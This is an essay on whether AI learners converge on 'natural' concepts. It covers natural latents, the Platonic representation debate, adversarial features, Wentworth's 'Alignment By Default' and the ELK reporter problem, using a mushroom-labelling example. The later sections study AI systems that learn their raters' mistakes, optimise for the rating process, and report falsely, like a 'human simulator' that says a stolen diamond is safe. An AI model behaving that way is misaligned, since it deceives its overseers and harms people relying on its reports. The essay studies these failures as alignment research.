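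### What the two learners must already agree on

The guarantee requires Alice and Bob to make the same predictions about X1 and X2, which excludes the grue problem from the start.

Suppose explorers discover a new mineral. Alice thinks its crystals are all green or all blue, while Bob thinks they are all grue or all bleen. Let X1 be the colour of a crystal that someone examines before 1 January 2030 and X2 the colour of one that nobody examines until later. Alice expects X1 and X2 to match and Bob expects them to differ, so the theorem does not apply to this pair of learners.

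Mediation and redundancy can't settle the dispute either, because both learners have a perfect natural latent. Alice can read off "green or blue" from either crystal, and Bob can read off "grue or bleen". Swapping the words "green" and "blue" for crystals examined after the date would turn Alice's probabilities into Bob's. Both conditions would hold exactly as before, because they depend on how much one observable reveals about another, not on what we call the colours. The conditions therefore preserve Goodman's symmetry between the two languages.

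Wentworth and Lorell do not claim to solve that problem. They ask whether learners whose predictions already agree can understand each other, which matters because such learners could still differ completely internally.

*Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) shows that the guarantee can fail completely, rather than weaken gradually, as the learners' predictions drift apart. In one example, a cable receives a million random bits. Alice is almost certain that the output copies the input, while Bob is almost certain that the cable is broken and the output is unrelated to the input. Each gives the other's view a probability of 2^−50, about one in a quadrillion.

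Alice's natural latent is the entire million-bit message, since it is present at both ends. Bob's is empty, because he sees no connection to explain. By the standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities, Alice and Bob are only about 50 bits apart. That is the amount of evidence needed to persuade either of them of the other's view, yet their natural latents differ by a million bits.

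The post also gives a partial repair. If both learners construct their latent variables by a particular method, the difference between those variables is bounded by an amount that depends on how much the learners' predictions differ. The bound loosens as the number of observables grows. One reader questioned whether a repair was needed, because a short paper reporting a decisive experiment can rightly change how neuroscientists divide up the brain. This seems a fair defence of learners who change their concepts in response to evidence, but it doesn't help someone who wants to be sure that a model still has the concept they have in mind.

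The amateur expects a white death cap to be harmless and a well-informed student expects it to be deadly, so they do not agree on every prediction. They may well agree about how a typical death cap looks, and the theorem could apply to those features, because X1 and X2 need not cover everything that the learners have views about. But the theorem gives no guarantee for mushrooms like the white death cap, where we most need to know which concept the student is using.

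### How to divide the data

Alice and Bob must also agree on how to divide what they observe into X1 and X2. The 2023 critique shows why this matters with two particles on a line. Suppose the particles are always close together and always on the same side of a marker. If we record each particle's position, we can work out the side from either position alone, so the side is redundant information. If we instead record their midpoint and the distance between them, we can work out the side only from the midpoint, so it is no longer redundant. The two descriptions contain the same information, and physicists use both.

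Wentworth replied that physics strongly favours one way of dividing the world. Things directly affect only what is near them, so we should divide the world into neighbouring regions of space and time. What the regions share then doesn't depend on how we describe the contents of each one. The critics remained doubtful because the centre of mass of many particles is a reasonable quantity to use but doesn't belong to any one small region.

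The reply rules out bizarre variables that mix distant places, but it leaves open which regions to compare. On AXRP, Filan imagined a house with two directional antennas, one broadcasting *The Simpsons* and the other the heart rates of everyone inside. Wentworth agreed that the abstractions would differ between the two directions. Someone in the *Simpsons* beam could learn a lot about the cartoon but nothing about the residents' health.

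### Two panels of amateurs

The same choice can decide whether the true concept or the supervisor-error concept counts as natural. Suppose the amateur's 1,000 mushrooms are 500 death caps and 500 members of one harmless species. As before, 450 of the death caps and 50 of the harmless mushrooms have green caps, so colour and species don't match in 10% of cases.

Two panels of 101 amateurs each now vote on every photograph. Every amateur goes by cap colour and independently presses the wrong button one time in ten. Let X1 be the first panel's votes on a photograph and X2 the second panel's votes.

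Cap colour is a natural latent over these votes. It is redundant because we can infer it from the majority vote in either panel. The chance that most of the 101 people in a panel press the wrong button is less than one in a billion billion. Colour also mediates between the panels, because once we know the cap is green, the slips in one panel give no information about the slips in the other.

Species fails both conditions. If most of the first panel votes "death cap", we know that the cap is green, but there is still a 10% chance that the mushroom is harmless. The remaining uncertainty is

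−0.1 log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.47 bits,

so species misses redundancy by 0.47 bits. It misses mediation by the same amount. Suppose we already know that the mushroom is a death cap, and the first panel votes "harmless". The cap must then be white, so the second panel will almost certainly vote "harmless" too. Even when we know the species, each panel's votes tell us about 0.47 bits about the other's. These are large gaps, because the species of a mushroom in this collection is worth only 1 bit in total.

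The central theorem implies that anything that fully explains why the panels agree must determine the cap colour. A student that represented only the species could not fully explain the agreement, even with more amateurs on the panels.

Now suppose that X1 and X2 are laboratory results instead of votes. X1 is an examination of the mushroom's spores and toxins, and X2 is a DNA barcode, a short stretch of DNA that biologists use to identify species. If each result reveals the species and the two have nothing else in common, then species is the natural latent, and colour fails both conditions.

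| Observables | Gap for cap colour (mediation, redundancy) | Gap for species (mediation, redundancy) |
|---|---|---|
| Votes of the two panels | about 0 and 0 bits | 0.47 and 0.47 bits |
| Spores and toxins; DNA barcode | 0.47 and 0.47 bits | about 0 and 0 bits |

Now the student gets both kinds of evidence. X1 contains one panel's votes and the toxins, and X2 contains the other panel's votes and the barcode. The natural latent is then colour and species together, because either half of the evidence reveals both, and they explain the whole connection between the halves. Colour and species jointly contain 1.47 bits of information.

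A defender of the hypothesis could object that the votes of two panels are an artificial choice. Species helps to predict DNA, toxins, habitat and who will end up in hospital, so it is useful for a much wider range of questions than the amateurs' verdict. Wentworth gave the same answer about whales, and it is a good reason to expect a capable student to have the concept "death cap".

It gives no reason for the student to lack the other concept. In discussing the hypothesis, Wentworth has agreed that an otherwise unnatural concept can become natural if influential enough agents use it, because everyone else then needs it to predict what will happen. For example, if the amateurs' field guide sells well, doctors and market inspectors will have reason to keep track of which mushrooms people take for death caps.

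The mathematics therefore gives some reason to think that the true concept is available to the student, and the same reason to think that the supervisor-error concept is. It does not show which of the two a student will use after training on the amateur's labels. Wentworth took up that question in his essay "Alignment By Default".

### The 2023 critique and the replies

The choice of variables was only one of the 2023 critique's objections, and Wentworth accepted much of what it said.

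Some of the early results held only at infinite distance. The rotation of a gear matters to someone standing a few feet away but makes no detectable difference in another galaxy, so a theorem about what survives at infinity would leave it out. Wentworth agreed with this objection and said he had underestimated the difficulty of handling finite distances. The 2025 theorems largely meet the objection, because they apply to any two observables and give explicit error bounds.

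The critics also noted that nobody had proved the summaries are small, although Wentworth had once called this basically proven. He conceded that he had been overexcited. The newer theorems don't prove it either, and the message in the cable is a natural latent that is a million bits long. The claim that our world mostly has compact summaries remains empirical, supported by examples such as gases and gears.

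*Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* set out a plan to build an "abstraction thermometer", a tool that would find the natural abstractions in any environment so that researchers could compare them with human concepts. Two years later, nobody had run a major test of the hypothesis. Wentworth answered that he had done small experiments on networks that recognise handwritten digits, and that he was trying to find the right theory quickly rather than build a case to convince outsiders. The field has stayed small. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions* estimates that the equivalent of one to ten people work on it full time, and lists related theories such as Sam Eisenstat's "Condensation".

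The most important objection for the amateur's student concerns how a learner stores what it knows. The theorems show that one variable determines another, but not that anyone could compute the second from the first. The critics' example is a cryptographic function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. An encrypted message contains all the information in the original, but it is useless to someone who can't decrypt it. Wentworth himself said on AXRP that a system could in principle encrypt everything on the way in, decrypt it on the way out, and still behave perfectly. He expects training to favour more orderly systems, because they keep working when the data or the network's internal settings change a little.

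A learner could also make a concept hard to find without encrypting it. A review of *Natural Latents: The Math* points out that a learner with plenty of computing power might replace the concept "tree" with a complete catalogue of types of tree. We could still use the catalogue to work out whether something is a tree, but "tree" would not appear in it as a single item.

Wentworth said that he totally agreed with the objection about storage and that it had become his main line of work. The objection directly affects availability, which requires the student to have a *simple* internal representation of the true concept. The theorems allow a student to know enough to identify every death cap but to store that knowledge in a form that a few hundred labels could not pick out.

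## Whether different learners form the same concepts

The theorems about natural latents don't establish whether real networks store concepts in a simple form or whether networks trained differently store them similarly, but researchers have tried to measure both.

### Comparing nearest neighbours

A neural network turns each input into a long list of numbers, its *representation* of that input. If we think of each list as a point in a space with many dimensions, inputs that the network treats as similar lie close together. Two networks use different dimensions, so we can't compare their numbers directly, but we can compare which inputs each network places close together.

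In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) compared vision models with language models. They gave pictures from Wikipedia to a vision model and the pictures' captions to a language model. For each picture they found the nearest other pictures in the vision model, and for its caption the nearest other captions in the language model. The score is the average share of neighbours common to both lists. If a photograph of a death cap and its caption share three of their ten neighbours, that pair scores 0.3.

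The better a language model was at predicting text, the more closely its representations matched those of vision models. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on many tasks resembled one another more than the weak ones did. Huh and colleagues concluded that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, which they named after Plato's idea of an ideal reality behind appearances. They suggested three causes: fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger models can get closer to the best representation, and training favours simple solutions.

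Huh and colleagues also considered an idealised world in which every picture or sentence captures an event without losing information. They proved that networks that learn there by judging which observations occur close together will end up with the same similarities, whether they learn from pictures or text. Real captions leave out most of what a picture shows, so the proof doesn't apply directly to real models. As a real example, they worked out how similar colours are from how often they occur together in photographs. The result roughly matched both human perception and what language models learn from text.

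The highest score between a vision model and a language model was only about 0.16, meaning they shared fewer than two neighbours in ten. Chance would give about 0.01. Huh and colleagues left open whether 0.16 indicates poor agreement or strong agreement obscured by noise.

### How the result has held up

Some measures of similarity give a positive score even to unrelated networks. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two reasons. Wide networks describe each picture with so many numbers that, in a small sample, some of them will match by chance. Deep networks have many layers, and researchers often compare every pair of layers and report the best match. Greater depth therefore creates more opportunities for a chance match, since two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs to compare and two 48-layer networks have 2,304.

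To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled one network's inputs so that any remaining similarity was due to chance. They then rescaled the scores so that the level rarely exceeded by chance became zero. If that level is 0.5, a raw score of 0.6 becomes (0.6 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.2. After this correction, the trend towards convergence largely disappeared from the measures that compare whole layouts. The networks still matched in which items were nearest neighbours, but not in the distances between those neighbours.

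This result may not mean that networks agree only about small neighbourhoods. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the earlier comparison changed both the scale and whether distances counted. The paper therefore uses a large-scale measure that ignores distances when comparing networks. For each network, it joins all the inputs into a single tree using the least total length of line. A thousand pictures need 999 lines, and the score is the share of lines that two networks' trees have in common. Agreement on the lines survived the correction and generally grew with the size of the models, but it weakened as the lengths of the lines had to match more closely.

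Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, raise a more serious problem. The original test used only 1,024 pictures, so a picture's nearest neighbour might not be much like it. If the collection contains only one other car, both models will pick it. With millions of pictures, the vision model may pick a car in the same pose, while the language model may pick a caption about the same make.

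When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the collection to 15 million, the score between vision and language models for ten neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008, or about one shared neighbour for every twelve pictures. The measure still worked, since pairs of vision models and pairs of language models scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections. The score between vision and language also held steady when the neighbourhood always contained the nearest 1% of the collection. The two kinds of model therefore agree on broad categories much better than on details.

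Koepke and colleagues also tested 55 language models, including recent ones. Models that scored higher on tests of knowledge and reasoning no longer matched the vision model more closely, although part of the old trend continued on two simpler language benchmarks.

One of their results is hard to reconcile with the idea that agreement is always worst on the details. They compared how text and vision models rank the distances between pictures in a collection of labelled photographs. Over the whole collection, agreement was 51–58% of the level that two vision models reach with each other, but within single classes it was 77–85%.

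Fine distinctions matter most for the amateur's student. Vision and language models could agree perfectly about mushrooms, cars and churches and still disagree about a death cap and a green look-alike. Average agreement can also be high even if the models disagree about a few odd cases, such as the white death cap. *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion* (2026) introduces a measure of how much vision models agree about a single picture, and shows that choosing pictures by this measure changes how well vision models match language models.

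However, two models can agree poorly even if both have the concept. Six language models ranked the details within classes almost identically, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. Each kind of model seems to represent fine distinctions consistently but arrange them in its own way.

### Convex regions and consistent directions

A concept is easier to pick out with a few labels if its instances lie together in the network's space. The convex regions that Gärdenfors proposed for natural properties would have this form. Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues (2023), in *On convex decision regions in deep network representations*, measured convexity in two ways:

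- They drew a straight line between two inputs that the network puts in the same class, marked ten points along it, and counted how many of those points the rest of the network also puts in that class.
- They linked each input to its ten nearest neighbours, found the shortest path between two members of a class, and counted how many steps on the path belong to the class.

Regions were approximately convex in networks for images, text, audio, human movement and medical scans. Further training on labels generally made them more convex. After this training, networks also tended to be better at recognising the classes that had been more convex before it. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) makes the related proposal that concepts in the vision model DINO are convex regions built around extreme examples.

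These results give some support to availability, since they suggest that many concepts already have a compact form before anyone supplies labels. They don't show whether the concepts are the right ones. Tětková and colleagues used the classes the network itself assigns, and in the last layer the regions for those classes are convex in the straight-line sense whatever the network has learned. A network that sorted mushrooms by cap colour could score as well as one that sorted them by species.

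A network might also represent a concept differently in different settings. Subtracting a network's average representation of harmless green mushrooms from its average for green death caps gives a direction in its representation space. If the same subtraction for white mushrooms gives the same direction, a *probe* (a simple classifier trained on the network's internal activity) that learned to recognise death caps among green mushrooms should also work on white ones.

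Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, worked out how closely two such directions match at the end of training, in a simplified network with two concepts:

α = (1 − √(ν_in ν_out)) / (1 + √(ν_in ν_out))

Here α is 1 if the directions match exactly and 0 if they are at right angles. The two ν terms measure how strongly the concepts are entangled in the inputs and in the training targets, compared with how clearly the concept of interest stands out. α is 0.6 if both terms are ¼, and 1 if either is zero.

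In this theory, a concept's form depends on the training targets as well as the world. In a deeper network trained on pictures of coloured shapes, the match stayed well below 1. A concept can therefore be more or less available to a student, because the student might recognise both green and white death caps but represent them too differently for labels on the green ones to carry over to the white ones.

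### Features that people do not see

Image classifiers can make mistakes that no person would make. If someone slightly changes the pixels of a panda photograph in a way chosen to mislead the classifier, it may label the image a gibbon with 99% confidence. Such an image is called an *adversarial example*. Many researchers had assumed that these errors came from noise or quirks in a particular training set.

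Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, tested another explanation, that the tiny changes carry real information about the classes:

1. They took a photograph, say of a dog, and chose a new class for it, such as cat.
2. They altered the pixels slightly until a trained network classified it as a cat. To a person it still looked like a dog.
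3. They labelled the altered picture "cat" and repeated this for the whole training set.
4. They trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

To a person, the new training set looks mislabelled throughout. The table shows accuracy on two standard collections of photographs. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so random guessing would be about 10% accurate on it.

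| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, with the new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, with the same new class for every member of an old class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The most striking result is the 43.7% score in the last row. If every dog in the training set is labelled "cat", a network that relied on visible features would call real dogs cats and get almost everything wrong. The score means that the network learned other features, which people can't see but which also distinguish ordinary dogs from ordinary cats.

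Different networks seem to learn similar features of this kind. Ilyas and colleagues trained networks of five designs on the altered pictures. The designs that learned most from them were also fooled most often by adversarial examples made for a different network. So networks can converge on features that people don't share.

Several research groups published comments on the experiment, and even the initially sceptical ones replicated and extended the results, according to *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*. The remaining dispute is about what the features are. A lens flare in a photograph helps to predict a bright light nearby, but the camera produces it and it isn't part of the scene. Adversarial features may similarly be artefacts of how deep networks process images. Or they may be real properties of dogs and cats that our eyes miss. In that case, Quine's argument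 gives no reason to distrust them, since he never showed that a different starting point for science would do worse than our own sense of similarity.

One test is whether the features still help a network that learns by a different method. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) makes this comparison and, as its title indicates, disagrees with Ilyas and colleagues. A feature that helps with only one training method is probably a shortcut peculiar to that method, but it would still affect the judgements of a student trained that way.

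Changing the training can bring a network's categories closer to ours. Fort and colleagues gave a classifier several copies of each picture at different resolutions and required its answer to stay the same across them. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, a blog post from May 2026, reports that the changes needed to fool such a classifier made sense to people. One attack turned a cloud into a mountain by drawing a dark outline and using the white of the cloud as snow. Another turned an elephant into a dinosaur by colouring it green and adding spikes. Defences against adversarial examples have often failed once attackers adapted to them, so the readable changes matter more here than any claim that the classifier is hard to fool.

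### Convergence without natural concepts

The post uses this result to question what we can learn about the world from convergence. Sharks, dolphins and the extinct ichthyosaurs have similar bodies despite their very different ancestors, because all had to swim fast without wasting energy. Their shape also depends on having a spine. Squid, which have no spine, hunt in the same water and look nothing like sharks.

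*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* proposes that learners' concepts converge when they have similar data, aims and limits on memory and computing power. Some pressures toward convergence are nearly universal. For example, almost any learner would save effort by treating an apple as one object rather than tracking its atoms. Others depend on the learner's senses, its design or the human writing it learns from.

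On this view, two learners may agree on ordinary cases but disagree when someone optimises hard for the concept. Classifiers recognise apples well, but the picture they score as most apple-like may not look like an apple to us. The main worry in the post is that AI models' concept of goodness will behave the same way. Some people take the conduct of Claude Opus 3, a model made by Anthropic, as a sign that training has found a general concept of good. If that concept resembles ours only on familiar cases, powerful systems that pursue it could find cases where the two differ.

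Fort's experiment supports the distinction between convergent and natural concepts, because the photographs stayed the same while the concepts changed with the training. Someone who believes in natural abstractions could reply that objects keep their identity whether we see them from near or far, so training across resolutions taught the network a fact about the world that ordinary training had missed.

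One commenter asked how a concept could fail to reflect the world if many kinds of learner find it useful and the only pressures they share are to predict well and save resources. This is a good objection when learners share only those general pressures, but it is weaker for language models, which also share training data from the internet and much of their design.

The same commenter guessed that "good" is not a natural abstraction. Another thought that human cultures might converge on it, because people evolved as social primates, but that intelligent creatures that lived like ants might not. A third replied that instincts are different from concepts, since people have the concepts of selfishness and altruism without being completely selfish or completely altruistic. By the same reasoning, a model could have the concept of good without sharing our motives.

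The longest exchange was about whether concepts need a privileged space of qualities, which the participants called "thingspace". One commenter argued that things that cluster in one space may not cluster in another. For example, a very dark red and a very dark green are close together if we measure colours by their amounts of red, green and blue, but far apart if we use hue. On this argument, clusters are natural only if the space is natural, though learners can converge on the same clusters if they merely happen to use similar spaces.

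A defender of natural abstractions replied that the theory uses information, not distance, and so doesn't need clusters. The defender drew dots at random from two bell-shaped distributions, then warped the picture smoothly without merging any points. The dots no longer formed two clusters, but the shortest way to describe them was still as draws from two sources, and that description was often enough to work out which source a dot came from.

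The example shows that a concept can exist without a visible cluster, but we still have to prefer some descriptions to others. Infinitely many warps would turn two bell-shaped distributions into the same overall pattern, and they would divide the dots between the two sources differently. To choose among them, we have to count some warps as simpler, and we can't work out which from measures of information alone, just as we can't use those measures alone to choose between green and grue.

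### Agreement among models that learn from people

Most models in these comparisons learned from text and pictures that people produced. Willison (2024) quotes an OpenAI engineer who had trained many generative models and found that almost any large enough model, trained for long enough on the same dataset, "converges to the same point". If so, agreement between such models is mainly evidence about their data. *an ontology of representations limits of universality* similarly concludes that current models converge on the human-scale world "as filtered through human instruments and theories".

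Even the colour result may partly reflect human vision. Photographs and colour words might give similar layouts partly because both record the same light, and partly because most cameras record red, green and blue to match the three types of colour receptor people have. A species with different receptors would probably build different cameras and use different colour words, and its photographs and words might agree just as well.

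The data also contains human mistakes. Huh and colleagues expect larger models to exaggerate the biases in their data less, but to reflect those biases more accurately. So if two models learn from the same mushroom forums, they will agree more closely about what a beginner would say about a white death cap as they converge.

Agreement between learners also doesn't settle what a shared representation is about. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) connects this to the *disjunction problem* in philosophy. If part of a network becomes active for both death caps and green look-alikes, it might represent death caps and sometimes be wrong, or it might represent "death cap or green look-alike" and always be right. Finding the same pattern in a second network doesn't tell us which, because that network could have the same ambiguity.

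*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) also accepts that representations align but rejects the Platonic interpretation. Huh and colleagues describe the endpoint of convergence in terms of the probabilities of events in the world. The 2026 paper objects that a set of probabilities is not itself a representation, so representations can't be converging on it.

Agreement between learners would be better evidence for the true concept if their data did not contain the same people's mistakes. For example, one network could learn from the DNA of a set of mushrooms and another from unlabelled photographs of the same mushrooms. If both networks grouped white death caps with green ones, beginners' opinions could not explain their agreement.

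## Whether fallible labels lead a student to the true concept

Networks that have learned from a lot of data often represent familiar concepts compactly, so a capable student may well have the concept "death cap" before the amateur labels anything. The remaining question is one of selection, meaning whether training on the amateur's labels leads the student to use that concept. In *Alignment By Default* (2020), John Wentworth described how this could happen even when some labels are wrong. He thought it would probably fail, but his account is unusually clear about what success would require.

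### Wentworth's argument

Wentworth wrote about training an AI to act on human values, but his argument applies to any concept that people can label only imperfectly.

Wentworth begins with a simulation of a forest that tracks every molecule. It could predict anything we might observe about the trees, so in one sense it contains everything there is to know about them, but it has no list of trees. To find a tree in the simulation, we would need a further rule that says which arrangements of molecules count as one, and accurate predictions don't give us that rule. Wentworth concludes that the hard part is pointing to a concept inside a model, not getting a model that contains it.

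Neural networks trained to predict are more convenient than the simulation, because in many of them a single neuron or a single direction in the representation space responds to trees. Wentworth explains this with the natural abstraction hypothesis. He gave a 70% chance that a broad class of predictive systems would develop a similarly simple representation of human values. This is a bolder claim than the one about trees, because values are properties of people rather than objects in their own right. He reasoned that the concept "human" contains information about what people value, roughly as "tree" contains information about how trees branch.

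Next, developers train a student on data about what people want, and let it use the concepts the network already has. The data come from a fallible process, but the student can still score well by using the true concept to predict what that process will produce. Wentworth calls the true concept, used this way, "a proxy for our proxy". For example, a student that labels mushrooms could answer "death cap" whenever its own representation of death caps is active, and would then match 900 of the amateur's 1,000 labels.

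This works only if the labels are good enough for the student to learn that the true concept predicts them, but too poor for it to work out how the labeller actually decides. Wentworth warned that there might be no level of label quality that meets both conditions. If the student did have a simple representation of human values, he put the chance of success at 10–20%. Multiplying that by a 70% chance that the student has such a representation gives 7–14%, which fits his overall estimate of about 10%.

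Wentworth expected most training objectives to miss the window, because even a little data would show the student that the labels follow something other than human values. Developers could try many objectives and keep the models that seem to behave well, but that favours models that look right to the developers, whose judgement is fallible too. He considered this the most likely way for the approach to fail.

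### The window in bits

We can make the window exact by comparing description lengths. Suppose the student looks for the shortest complete record of *n* labels. Half of the labels are "death cap", half are "harmless", and 10% are wrong. The student has three options:

- It can record each label separately without using any concept, which amounts to guessing and takes *n* bits.
- It can use the true concept and list the labels that this concept gets wrong. Suppose that it takes 50 bits to specify the true concept, which is enough to pick one concept out of about a quadrillion. With 10% of the labels wrong, the list of mistakes takes about 0.469 bits per label, so the total is 50 + 0.469*n*.
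- It can use the supervisor-error concept, which predicts every label. This takes *K* bits, however many labels there are.

The true concept gives a shorter record than guessing when 50 + 0.469*n* is less than *n*, which first happens at 95 labels. It gives a shorter record than the supervisor-error concept when 50 + 0.469*n* is less than *K*. If the labeller's mistakes follow a complicated rule, so that *K* is 250, the true concept gives the shortest record of the three from 95 to 426 labels.

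| Labels | Guessing | True concept | Error concept, *K* = 250 | Error concept, *K* = 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 bits | 73 | 250 | 70 |
| 100 | 100 | 97 | 250 | 70 |
| 300 | 300 | 191 | 250 | 70 |
| 500 | 500 | 284 | 250 | 70 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 519 | 250 | 70 |

The last column describes a student that already models people well and needs only 20 more bits to specify "what this labeller would call a death cap" than to specify "death cap". For this student the true concept never gives the shortest record. Guessing is at least as good up to 70 labels, and after that the error concept gives the shortest record. With these figures, the window exists only if *K* is more than about 95 bits. A student that gets better at modelling people can therefore lose the window even if the mushrooms and the labels stay the same. For the amateur there is probably no window, since "has a green cap"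 may well take fewer bits than "death cap".

More accurate labels widen the window. If only 2% of them are wrong, the list of mistakes takes 0.141 bits per label. The window then runs from 59 to 1,414 labels when *K* is 250, and from 59 to 141 when *K* is 70.

Wentworth wanted noisy data, and random noise can help by widening the window. Suppose the labeller still makes systematic mistakes on 10% of cases, and a faulty keyboard also flips one label in five at random. The labels then take more bits to encode under either concept, and the error concept saves only 0.105 bits per label instead of 0.469. When *K* is 250, the window moves to between 289 and 1,908 labels. The student needs more labels than before to learn the true concept, but many more to learn the labeller's mistakes. When *K* is 70, there is still no window.

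Training only roughly resembles a search for the shortest record. The calculation also treats the mistakes as unpredictable to a student without the error concept, and it allows only three options. A real student could learn part of the labeller's habit. If a 40-bit addition to the true concept explained half of the mistakes, the two together would give a shorter record than the true concept alone after 220 labels, about half as many as before.

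### The concept that fits best

One reader of Wentworth's essay objected that a system that predicts well would have not only a concept of human values but also several concepts of what different groups of people *say* about values. If the labels come from what people say, one of those concepts will probably fit them better than the true one. Wentworth agreed, and said this was why he expected the approach to fail even if the natural abstraction hypothesis was right. The reader also suggested temporarily removing the concepts of what people say, which may be easier to identify than the true one, but didn't expect this to work.

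Leo Gao (2023), in *Some thoughts on human abstractions*, traces the objection to how people use a concept. Someone deciding whether things are trees follows a procedure that a good enough fake can fool. A model that predicts this person needs to represent the procedure, including how it handles fakes. The person is also trying to pick out real trees, and would accept corrections from a biology textbook. So we could define the real concept as the one the person would reach after all such corrections. But the corrections might never settle, or might settle on something wrong, and their end point is much less useful than the present procedure for predicting what the person will do next.

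Gao adds that telling the model that we mean what is *actually* a tree wouldn't solve the problem, because the model still has to connect those words to one of its concepts.

This seems right about predicting people, but models also have to predict things like hospital reports, which depend on the species. Gao still hopes that the real concept will be easy to derive from the model's best picture of the world. In that case, strong enough supervision might make it the easier one to use. But Gao worries that as models become more capable, their picture of the world will move further from ours.

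In *The Plan* (2023), Wentworth still thought that the natural abstractions part of his argument would work. He expected the trouble to come from rewarding networks in the obvious ways and fixing problems as they appear. He quoted Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, who says that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". In the calculation, "compactly describable" means that *K* is small.

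More examples would not help much if Yudkowsky is right. In the dialogue *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* (2023), the other participant asked Wentworth whether a trillion varied examples of happy situations would identify the concept of happiness well enough. Wentworth replied that an AI would form a roughly human concept of happiness without any labels, but he expected that optimising it against people's ratings would make it aim for its concept of the rating process instead. A trillion examples would rule out many concepts that fit the ratings by chance, but not the concept of the process that produced them.

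Wentworth does not require perfect ratings. If a student scores every option within ε of its true value, the student can overrate the option it chooses by at most ε and underrate the best option by at most ε. Its choice is therefore at most 2ε worse than the best.

Systematic errors break this guarantee because they are large in particular cases, even if they are small on average. Of the 500 mushrooms that the amateur labels "harmless", 50 are white death caps. Suppose a restaurant uses a student with the amateur's concept to find the cheapest harmless mushrooms. White death caps could be the cheapest, because nobody who recognises them will buy them. The restaurant would then serve only death caps, even though nine in ten of the mushrooms that the student calls harmless are harmless.

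### Later estimates

Some people became more hopeful after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. *Simulators Increase the Likelihood of Alignment by Default* (2023) raises the estimated chance of alignment by default from 10% to about 30%. It argues that a language model can imitate many characters from its training text, and that further training on human ratings mostly selects one of them. The text contains many people who act on human values and hardly anyone with a bizarre goal such as filling the world with trees, so this training is much more likely to select a decent character than a bizarre one.

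This is a good reason to worry less about bizarre goals. It is a weaker reason to expect the student to avoid its supervisor's mistakes, because the text includes writing by beginners as well as mycologists, and the amateur's labels fit a beginner's judgments better than a mycologist's.

Wentworth's 2025 update to *The Plan* gives no new estimate. He still hopes to understand models well enough to find a good target among their internal concepts and direct the models to it, without relying on labels to choose it. One commenter doubted that the right concepts would be there, because "love" and "humour" may be natural for minds built like ours but much less natural for an AI.

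### Translating knowledge or simulating a person

Christiano and colleagues name the two things a student could learn. In their camera example, the AI guards a diamond in a vault. Developers add a second component, the *reporter*, which uses the AI's internal calculations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They train the reporter on answers from people who watch the video.

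A *direct translator* puts what the AI has worked out about the diamond into human terms. A *human simulator* predicts what a person would believe after watching the predicted video. They give the same answer whenever people can tell what happened. If a thief takes the diamond and leaves a convincing fake, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone and the human simulator reports that it is safe.

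The amateur's student could likewise either translate its own representation of the species into the word "death cap" or simulate the amateur looking at the photograph.

Christiano and colleagues mostly assume that the training answers contain no mistakes, so both reporters fit them equally well. The amateur's student is worse off, because the simulator fits its flawed labels better than the other reporter does.

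One remedy is to collect correct answers in cases that would fool an ordinary observer. For example, a trusted person could operate the vault, try to deceive the people watching, and then write down what really happened. A mushroom grower could similarly photograph white death caps from a known stock. A reporter that simulates an ordinary observer would get these cases wrong.

But the reporter could instead simulate an ideal observer who checks for every trick a person might think of. Such a reporter would pass the new tests and still miss tampering that relies on physics nobody understands. This problem matters more when the AI knows things that no person could check than it does for mushrooms, whose species a laboratory can identify.

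### Penalties that might favour translation

Developers could also change the training to favor the direct translator even when both reporters fit the answers. Christiano and colleagues looked for such a method by proposing one and then trying to describe a possible situation where it would fail.

A penalty on complexity could favor a direct translator over a human simulator, but only while the translator is simpler. The simulator has to contain a model of how people reason, while the translator needs only a sort of dictionary. That dictionary grows as the AI's picture of the world becomes less like ours. If the AI thought in terms of atoms or fields, the dictionary might need a very long rule for how many people are in a room. At some point, it would be longer than the model of human reasoning.

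If the answers are perfect, the calculation with labels has no list of mistakes to include, so the result depends only on whether the true concept takes fewer than *K* bits to describe. The natural abstraction hypothesis would help here, because a short dictionary is enough if the AI's concepts already resemble ours.

Christiano and colleagues had more hope for a penalty on computing time. The AI has already worked out where the diamond is, and a direct translator can reuse that work, while a human simulator has to infer from the video what a person would believe. The penalty could still fail if that inference is easy in the training cases and the AI's model is so large that looking up the answer takes longer.

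In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center, which did the work on the vault, held a contest for better ideas. It received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, according to its *ELK prize results*. *ELK prize results* also describes a counterexample to each of the main types of proposal.

One proposal was to penalise sudden changes in the answers, which might favour the direct translator over the human simulator. Suppose a thief repeatedly puts up a screen that shows the diamond in place, and each attempt takes half as long as the last. On the tenth attempt the screen goes up between two frames of the video, so nobody watching can see it happen. The direct translator gives nearly the same answer for the ninth and tenth attempts, but the human simulator switches from "gone" to "safe".

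The same test could expose a student that simulates the amateur. Along a row of death caps whose colours fade gradually from green to white, the amateur's answer changes at some point, even though they are all the same species. A penalty on sudden changes in the answer would favour the true concept if the student represents neighbouring mushrooms in the row as similar.

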